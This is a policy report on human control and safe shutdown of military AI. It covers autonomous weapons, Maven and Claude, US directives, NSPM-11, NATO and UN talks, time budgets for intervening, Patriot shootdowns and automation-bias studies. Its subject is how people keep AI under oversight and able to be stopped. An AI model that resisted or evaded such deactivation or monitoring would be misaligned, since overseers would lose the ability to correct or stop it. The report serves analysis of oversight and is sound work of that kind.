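# Human control and safe shutdown of military AI systems

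## What does it mean to control a military AI system and to shut it down?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, in uncrewed vehicles, and in software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets. Controlling such a system means being able to see what it does and to change it in time to matter. Shutting it down can mean anything from calling off a single attack to withdrawing a programme that thousands of staff rely on. Weapons that fire by themselves have existed for decades, but AI is now used in much more of the military's ordinary work. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's count of about 50,000 users of the US military's main targeting software in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

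### The systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. This definition follows a 2023 directive of the US Department of Defense (the Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the definition depends mainly on the operator's role and has little to do with technological sophistication. Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, qualifies even though it dates from the 1970s and needs no AI. According to Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy*, sailors switch such a gun on and set limits for features such as speed and angle of approach. The gun then searches for, tracks and fires at whatever fits the profile, including friendly craft. The crew watches and can physically disable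 it. Operators cannot do this with the Harpy, a munition that flies a search pattern until it detects a radar of the right kind, then dives into it.

There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the confusion as a gap in the Pentagon's own plans. Some analysts want a broader definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that picks targets and decides when to strike them is now a weapon system in its own right. Schraagen, by contrast, points out that people program the target criteria of even the Harpy, a loitering munition, so its autonomy is always "bounded" by earlier human choices.

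Uncrewed vehicles are a separate category, because many carry no weapon and a person may steer them the whole time. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, still in development, is meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a former Air Force secretary who compared the pilot to someone calling plays in American football. If the aircraft's software also chose what to shoot, it would be an autonomous weapon as well. Even an unarmed aircraft poses a problem that a ship's gun does not, because it moves far from its operator and depends on a radio link that can fail.

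Decision-support systems analyse information or propose actions for a person to decide on, and do not fire weapons themselves. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven gathers feeds from drones, satellites and other sources (179 of them at one US command in 2024) onto a single map. Computer-vision models find possible targets in the imagery and put a yellow box around each. The user picks one, compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by distance, fuel and time, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen.

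Large language models are trained on huge bodies of text and answer in ordinary language. Analysts can also use them to answer questions about the battlefield, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and draft courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model on the classified networks where Maven runs, and it powered these functions into 2026.

The gain in speed is large. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven and about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Harper quotes the Department's chief AI officer as saying that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war in Iran, or roughly 340 a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets an algorithm found first.

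### In the loop and on the loop

Officers and engineers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", or decision cycle. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, while with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. A study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He was describing humans in the loop. A crew supervising Phalanx is on the loop, and nobody is in or on the loop of a Harpy after launch.

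DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department to stop using these terms. One of his objections is that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which decision is being considered. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the decision is how to drive the car, but on the loop if it is only how far to stay behind the car in front. The same ambiguity arises for a fighter pilot whose uncrewed wingman breaks off its task to meet a sudden threat. Another objection is that the terms set no standard for what the person contributes, so someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop.

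Both complaints are fair, but the labels still indicate what happens when the operator does nothing, which matters for shutdown. If the operator is asleep, overloaded or cut off, an in-the-loop weapon does not fire, while an on-the-loop weapon keeps firing.

### What control consists of

A person in control of a system can see what it is doing, understand why, and intervene in time. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, draws on NATO research to break control down further into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. They are knowledge of the situation, knowledge of the system, knowledge of how the system will probably behave, real freedom to choose among courses of action, the means to alter the system's behaviour, and time.

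Each ability can be missing while the others are present. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that steering had accidentally passed from one station on the bridge to another. The rudder worked and people stood at both stations, but the crew could not clearly tell which station was steering, and the ship turned into the tanker's path as they tried to regain control. The Navy blamed the crew, but federal investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made such errors more likely. No AI was involved, but any system that can pass control between people and software can fail in the same way.

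Human control can also fail because the operator has too little time. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator has to certify each target. According to DiNapoli, critics regard the operator as out of the loop altogether because the window is so short. Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal control" for cases where a person is present mostly to satisfy a policy and has too little time or understanding to affect the outcome.

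Sometimes nobody can supervise a system in real time, because an enemy is jamming communications or there are more machines than people to watch them. Control then has to be set beforehand, through limits on where, when and against what the system may act, and conditions under which it must abort. Schraagen thinks this is enough for a weapon like the Harpy, provided the testing was sound. The philosopher Linda Eggert, with whom he disagrees, replies that control before activation does little to show that none is required afterwards. On shutdown, Eggert has the stronger argument, because limits set in advance cover only what the planners foresaw. An operator shuts a system down in response to something unforeseen, such as an ambulance parked beside the radar.

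ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property that lets a controller "intervene in the functioning" of an AI system. The system must be able to present its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A system that can no longer receive or execute instructions, even if only because a communication link has broken, is in an "out of control state".

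"Meaningful human control", the phrase that dominates diplomatic debate about autonomous weapons, is a standard for judging whether a use of force is acceptable. It covers people and their training as well as the machine. States have never agreed on what it requires. DiNapoli compares four proposals. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, asks for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, asks for informed decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, and a tested weapon in trained hands. Its proposal is the only one of the four that does not require an ability to intervene. DiNapoli agrees with it on that point because many armed forces already use weapons that cannot be recalled. Schraagen raises the humanitarian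 concern that a strict rule could exclude precision-guided munitions and leave commanders with less precise ones.

Controllability and meaningful human control can therefore each exist without the other. The red-light operator may have a perfectly controllable weapon and no meaningful control over it. A guided missile that nobody can call back fails the ISO/IEC conditions in flight, yet under the think tank's definition the officer who chose its target with care had meaningful control. ISO/IEC also allows the controller to be another machine, which no version of meaningful human control could accept. ISO/IEC calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight, which seems right. For a commander, the practical measure is how far a person can observe the system, change what it does and stop it in the time available. Any further legal requirements are a separate matter.

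### What people mean by switching off

The most limited kind of shutdown is aborting an attack, where a person or the weapon's own programming calls off one engagement and the system stays in service. The Department's directive requires weapons to be designed to break off an engagement or get further input from the operator if they cannot complete it within the time and area the commander intended.

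A ground robot can halt by braking, but an aircraft cannot stop where it is, so for an aircraft "halt" has to mean some other manoeuvre, such as circling, landing or flying home.

Disabling a model or a service removes a software function for everyone who uses it, while the people and equipment around it keep working. If Claude were removed from Maven overnight, analysts would lose the assistant that answers questions and drafts plans, but the map and the yellow boxes would presumably remain, because separate computer-vision models produce the boxes. Replacing Claude with another model on classified networks is slow. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, said in 2026 that he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily".

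Officials end a programme through orders, contracts and budgets. A programme can continue after a supplier leaves, as Project Maven, which produced the Maven Smart System, did when Google left in 2018 after its employees protested and Palantir took over. The removal of Claude shows how easily cutting off a service can be confused with ending a programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, and that the Secretary of Defense then described a transition of up to six months. By CSIS's account, the President's own order also gave agencies six months. "Immediately cease" alone would mean cutting off the service at once, but with six months allowed, the order amounts to a wind-down, the planned withdrawal of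 a programme over time with something to replace it.

Confusing control of a military AI system with the ability to shut it down leads to bad arguments. For example, proof that a commander can abort any strike is not evidence that the force could operate the following week without the software that proposed the strike.

### When off is not safe

Engineers speak of putting a failing system into a safe state, which ISO/IEC defines as a state that does not "have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". A parked ground robot is in a safe state with its power off, because the worst likely result is an unfinished job. An aircraft that loses power in flight falls, possibly on someone, so its safe state involves keeping the engines and autopilot working until it lands.

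The safe state of a ship's missile defence is harder to define because it can change from minute to minute. When a friendly helicopter is approaching and no enemy is near, the safe setting for a gun that fires at anything matching its target profile is off. But if a missile is inbound, the ship may be lost if the gun is off. If both are in the air at once, neither setting meets the ISO/IEC definition, because each has unwanted consequences. In combat it makes more sense to define the safe state as the condition in which the system does least harm, and to accept that this depends on the system and the moment. ISO/IEC also counts an uncertain state as unsafe, which is a useful rule here because it means that an operator who no longer knows what a vehicle is doing should not assume that it is doing nothing.

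### An example: three desks in a headquarters

Decision-support software raises the same questions less visibly, and a simplified example of a headquarters helps to distinguish them. An intelligence cell uses AI to search its feeds and propose targets. A legal cell, which has no AI, reviews each proposal. A commander reads the proposal and the legal advice, then decides whether to strike. Real headquarters are more complicated. US doctrine divides targeting into six steps, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the damage. The legal review may also involve AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites reports that the US military in Iran used AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal.

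This headquarters formally has a human in the loop, but that doesn't establish how much control each person has. An analyst can open the drone footage behind a detection and check whether the object labeled a truck is one, though a tired analyst may accept the software's label without checking enough, a tendency known as automation bias. The lawyer sees what the analyst put in the file. The commander, who has the most power to stop a strike, sees a recommendation with a legal note attached and has the least direct view of how the software produced that recommendation.

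"Switch it off" would also mean something different to the commander, the analysts and the lawyers. The commander can cancel a strike and leave the AI running. If an uncrewed aircraft is already carrying out the strike, somebody has to recall it. Disabling the model would force the analysts to go back to searching the feeds by hand that same day, whereas ending the programme over six months would give them time to hire and retrain. The lawyers would keep their tools in either case, but the number of files they receive would change.

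## What do laws and military rules require?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, and the European Union's AI Act, the broadest civilian law on the technology, exempts systems used solely for military purposes. Armed forces instead work under the general law of war, their own governments' policies, and political promises between states. These instruments differ more in whom they bind than in what they require about stopping a system, because several repeat the same American sentence from 2020.

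### The law of war

The main legal duty to stop an attack predates military AI systems. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions and monitors respect for them, regards the duty as customary law that binds every party to a conflict.

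The duty to call off a mistaken attack applies only once somebody notices the mistake, and it does not expressly require weapons that can be recalled. An artillery crew, for example, does not break the law merely by firing a shell that cannot be called back. Much of the debate at the United Nations is about whether the law should also permit weapons that choose their own targets and cannot be recalled.

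### The Department's own policies

In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for combat and non-combat uses of AI. The "governable" principle requires the Department to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An advisory board had proposed a longer version of this principle that referred to "human or automated" disengagement. The adopted version omits those words, so it doesn't settle whether a person must be able to deactivate a system. The principles bind the Department's staff as internal policy, so a later Secretary could withdraw them.

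The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 without changing this central rule. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, found the new edition remarkably similar to the old one at first reading.

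The US directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often read it that way. American officials told UN experts in 2018 that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, and that a person can exercise judgement in deciding how, when and where to use the weapon. The directive recognises three levels of autonomy. Tan matches its "semi-autonomous" weapons roughly to a human in the loop and its "operator-supervised" weapons to a human on the loop. The directive also allows the third level, "autonomous", which has no such supervision.

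The directive covers stopping in more detail than any other instrument discussed here. Besides the rule on breaking off an engagement that exceeds the commander's intended time or area, it requires controls that show operators the state of the system and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, such as Phalanx.

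The directive's largest gap is its scope. It excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not itself a weapon, so it does not cover the Maven Smart System. Early in the 2026 Iran war, a missile hit a school close to a military base, killing 175 people, most of them girls (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, argued that Maven had relied on old information, because the school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If he is right, the failure lay in a database and the software that drew on it, and a missile that met every requirement of Directive 3000.09 would still have hit the school.

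Whether the human-judgement rule has survived 2026 is disputed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January memo on AI from the Department "apparently removed" it. In June, however, the President ordered the Department to update Directive 3000.09, which suggests that the directive, at least, was still in force.

That update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. There is no public report that the Department has issued a new edition, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

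### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered the update to the directive in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. The memorandum binds the Department, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and it covers all their AI, including decision-support systems. Like most presidential memoranda, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

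Under the heading "Assurance", the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action presumably includes switching a system off, but the memorandum does not explicitly require an off switch. The definition also includes no time limit, so a system that an operator can correct only after a missile has landed would arguably satisfy it.

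The memorandum is far more explicit about preventing outsiders from shutting down AI systems. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend, or "materially modify" one without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule addresses a real military concern, since a force that loses its software during an operation may be in danger, but it does not help a commander who wants to stop the software.

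NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. A framework issued alongside the Biden memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions on nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 contains no equivalent ban, though a classified annex was to follow.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the 90-day timetable in a letter to the Secretary of Defense (Gallego, 2026). He worried that a rapid rewrite could weaken procedures that ensure weapons work as intended, stay within set areas and "allow for termination". His six questions to the Department included how the new edition would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). He argued partly from military self-interest, since the United States could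 lose its bases and overflight rights in a host country if an accident killed civilians there.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could use the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill, to put the directive's main rules into statute, where a memorandum could not remove them. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill in June 2026 by 18 votes to 9.

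The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out what the committee's text would require. The Department would have to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The systems it covers would need:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it
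- methods for intervention or termination
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The text would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not prohibit using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

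Accounts differ on how much Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, contributed to this. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit him with an amendment that puts Directive 3000.09 into law. The Arms Control Association says the text mainly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of one that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly voted against the whole defence bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the President's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

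O'Shaughnessy and Oyer also write that the amendment would block the elimination of human involvement in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. This claim seems too strong, because the committee kept the directive's flexible word "appropriate", largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A weapon that selects its own targets could still be allowed. The bill would add permanence, along with more specific duties to provide a means of intervention and to keep records.

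None of this was law by late October. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such protections in the bill.

In September, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called on the Pentagon to ensure that it could immediately switch off AI systems built into US defence infrastructure, according to RT's *В США призвали Пентагон предусмотреть возможность немедленного отключения ИИ* (2026), a Russian state media report of what she told Fox News. Her statement has no legal force, but "immediately" is a stricter standard than anything the Department or the Senate committee has written down. That standard would need exceptions, most obviously for aircraft in flight.

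The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill with a similar aim, applies to companies rather than the armed forces. It would require the top AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their models (Knutsson, 2026, *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a catastrophic safety incident, and developers that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill could conflict with NSPM-11, since a developer that supplies the military would have to be able to disable its models under the bill but be unable to under NSPM-11. Running separate copies for military customers might satisfy both.

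### NATO, Britain and the 2023 declaration

In October 2021, NATO members agreed six principles for responsible use of AI in defence. The one on "governability" closely follows the American wording from 2020. It calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" when those systems behave in unintended ways. The principles cover all military AI. They are political commitments, and each member decides how to carry them out.

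Britain has turned its principles into internal rules. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is a directive to the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces that covers all AI, from weapons to office software. It implements a 2022 policy that requires "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the British standard is "context-appropriate human involvement". Project teams largely use their own safety and risk assessments to work out how to stop a particular system.

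According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's coalition partners use three different formulas for human judgement, all based on the same law. Allies may therefore agree on the law but disagree on whether a particular operator did enough.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has the widest membership of these documents. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It covers all military AI and is not legally binding. Under the declaration, states should have safeguards against failure, including the ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". It also provides, unlike the NATO principles, that if a system keeps learning after deployment, states should check, by monitoring or similar means, that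 its critical safety features have not degraded. An early draft included a commitment to human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the commitment is not in the final text.

### China's position

China emphasizes the ability to stop a weapon more than any Western government does. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable kinds. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control, which China takes to mean that it "can be suspended by human beings at any time". An unacceptable weapon has five features, one of which is that nobody can terminate it once it has started.

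China's unacceptable category appears to cover only weapons with all five features: they are lethal, act without any human control throughout their task, cannot be terminated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on this category would prohibit almost nothing. The suspension test alone would be demanding, and the Harpy, which no operator can stop after launch, would fail it. The paper is a negotiating position and does not bind anyone, including China's own forces.

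### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. A group of government experts has done most of the work. According to the United Nations (2025), the group's earlier task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument. The group agreed on such a set in 2026, although critics thought the text had been greatly weakened.

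The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide whether to turn these elements into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of 98 supporting states at the conference's midpoint. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

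The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed during the last night of talks. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol". Supporters settled first for an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then for one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still provided for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

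States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and will decide whether it is binding only after drafting it. Switzerland's ambassador, who presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The ambassador has a point that consensus ruled out anything stronger, but Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text in 2028.

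### How the instruments compare

The table compares the instruments on four points that matter for shutdown. The Senate bill's row is based on the Arms Control Association's description of the bill.

| Instrument | Covers decision support? | Time limit for stopping | Defined safe state | Duty to test the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Governable" principle (2020) | Yes | None | None | General testing of AI only |
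| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | None, but an attack must fit the commander's intended time | Partly: end the engagement or get operator input | Yes, for breaking off an engagement |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Yes | None | None | General testing only |
| Senate defence bill (not law) | Apparently, as "military AI" | None | Partly: manual control | General operational testing |
| NATO principles (2021) | Yes | None | None | General testing only |
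| JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Left to each project | Left to each project | Left to each project |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | None | None | General testing, plus checks on systems that keep learning |
| China's paper (2022) | No | "At any time", with no speed given | None | None |
| UN mandate for 2027–28 | No | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted |

The most detailed rules on stopping a system apply only to weapons. The instruments that cover software such as Maven contain little about stopping it beyond the word "deactivate", which could mean blocking one user, disabling a model or closing a whole service. No rule in the table specifies who should be able to stop the AI used by the analysts, lawyers and commander in the headquarters example, or what they should do afterwards.

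No instrument sets a general time limit for shutdown. This is partly sensible, because a gun that shoots down mortar rounds has to stop within seconds, while a planning tool can take longer. But the usual wording is so loose that a switch that took an hour to work would comply. China's "at any time" is similarly weak, because it covers when a person may give the order but not how soon the weapon must respond.

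Safe states get even less attention. The Senate bill's preference for manual control works when a trained person has a working link to the machine, but the operator loses manual control if an enemy jams the link. A better rule would require every programme to write down how fast each system must stop and what condition it should end up in, and to test both. That would suit fast and slow systems alike, but none of these texts clearly requires it.

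### Should the rules be binding?

Most governments at the conference held that the existing laws of war were written without automated targeting decisions in mind. The duty to cancel an attack, for example, depends on a person watching closely enough to see that something is wrong, and with an autonomous weapon there may be no such person. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed filling the gap with limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of use, together with human supervision that allows "timely intervention and deactivation".

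Supporters of binding rules can also point out how easily governments replace their own policies. President Biden's 2024 memorandum, for example, lasted less than twenty months. A commitment that a successor can cancel unilaterally gives little assurance to allies, or to a rival deciding whether to show restraint.

Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its case for flexibility has some merit, because a treaty written around today's systems could be out of date before it took effect, and NSPM-11 at least requires a yearly review of the weapons directive. A strict rule might also cover defensive guns that sailors have relied on for decades. Voluntary norms can also spread quickly. American wording about disengaging and deactivating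 systems spread to NATO in under two years and to dozens of other states by the end of 2023, while states in the CCW spent a decade without agreeing to negotiate.

One reason the sentence spread so easily, though, is that it demands so little. A government can endorse it without changing a single weapon.

A treaty on military AI would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether a weapon's software includes a working abort function, or whether the owner removed it after the inspection. Countries can also leave binding treaties. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia.

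In the near term, national legislation looks more promising than a treaty for the narrower goal of ensuring that people can stop these systems. Congress can demand test results, incident reports and targeting records from the Department that no foreign inspector could. But national legislation binds only one country, and critics of regulation will ask why American forces should accept limits that Russia and China do not. A reliable way to stop one's own weapons is not much of a concession to an enemy, however, and Gallego's concern about friendly fire would apply even if no other state had signed an agreement.

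Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Willing governments did this when they negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither ban.

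## Can a person intervene in time?

None of the main rules on military AI sets a general time limit for stopping a system. In practice, the limit depends on how fast the weapon moves and how fast people respond. A person can intervene only if the time available exceeds the time needed. Rough estimates of both show that a slow weapon can leave its operator as little time as a fast one.

### A time budget

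The time available to intervene is the distance to the point of harm divided by the speed of approach. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 kilometres away, closing at 1,000 metres per second, the crew has 20 seconds. If an operator sees a loitering munition heading for the wrong vehicle from 1 kilometre away at 50 metres per second, the operator also has 20 seconds, because the munition is 20 times slower but 20 times closer.

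The time needed to intervene is the total time taken by four steps: noticing the problem, deciding what to do, sending the command, and waiting for it to take effect. The table's figures for these steps are illustrative, not measured, and assume the same human reaction times in both cases.

| | Incoming missile | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 20 s | 20 s |
| Noticing | 4 s | 4 s |
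| Deciding | 8 s | 8 s |
| Sending the command | 1 s | 1 s |
| Taking effect | 10 s | 3 s |
| Time needed | 23 s | 16 s |
| Margin | 3 s too late | 4 s to spare |

Stopping the missile takes longer than stopping the munition because the crew has to hit the missile with an interceptor. Suppose the interceptor also flies at 1,000 metres per second and must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The missile gets that close after 15 seconds, and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to reach the same point, so the crew has to launch it within 10 seconds. The munition needs only one second to respond to the command and another two to turn away.

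A radar with 3 kilometres more range would give the crew just enough time. The crew could also authorise the system in advance to fire at anything that fits a missile's profile, which would remove the eight seconds of deciding. Saving that time is the main argument for automatic modes on ship defences.

The munition operator can also easily run out of time. If two munitions go wrong at once and the operator has to think about them one after the other, the second command takes effect after 24 seconds, which is too late. One person can supervise several munitions if they fail separately, but a fault in shared software could affect all of them at once.

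If the ship's crew runs out of time to act, an enemy missile hits the ship, whereas if the munition operator does, a friendly weapon hits the wrong vehicle. A failsafe can change what happens when nobody acts, but it doesn't give the crew or the operator more time to decide.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

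In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into one of the shootings. A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The inquiry found that the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the crew's training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

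A minute is three times as long as either time budget in the table. The crew had time to approve the shot, but they had little information beyond the classification, which was wrong. Waiting would have saved the airmen, but if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed the crew.

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot battery shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared on the battery's screens, and a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", intending the crew to prepare. But the software was in automatic firing mode, so the battery fired once the launchers were ready, without a separate order.

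Standby had been keeping the battery from firing, so taking the launchers out of standby had the same effect as ordering them to fire. The people involved did not realise this because they knew what each setting did but overlooked what the two settings would do together. More time before the order might have helped them, but once the launchers were "ready", there was almost no time to intervene before launch.

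People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good automated advice, which researchers call "algorithm aversion". In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

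### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias can lead a person either to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Nearly all the experiments below test errors of commission, which are easier to stage.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these studies, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as its tail shape. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. People changed their answers 23% of the time. This figure measures reliance on advice rather than automation bias, since some changes were improvements.

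People with an intermediate background in AI relied on the AI most. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. People with a little AI experience may therefore be more easily misled than those with none.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 of the earlier respondents, all 25 or younger with some university education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. In a further analysis that counted only the trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

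That is good news for armed forces, with some reservations. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit. They took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more common. They were also far better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than chance. Kahn and colleagues think military training explains at least part of the gap, but acknowledge that their design cannot prove it.

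They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is the more common problem. This figure probably overstates distrust. It is a share of 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if all easy rounds with AI advice were counted. If they were all counted, the figure includes rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

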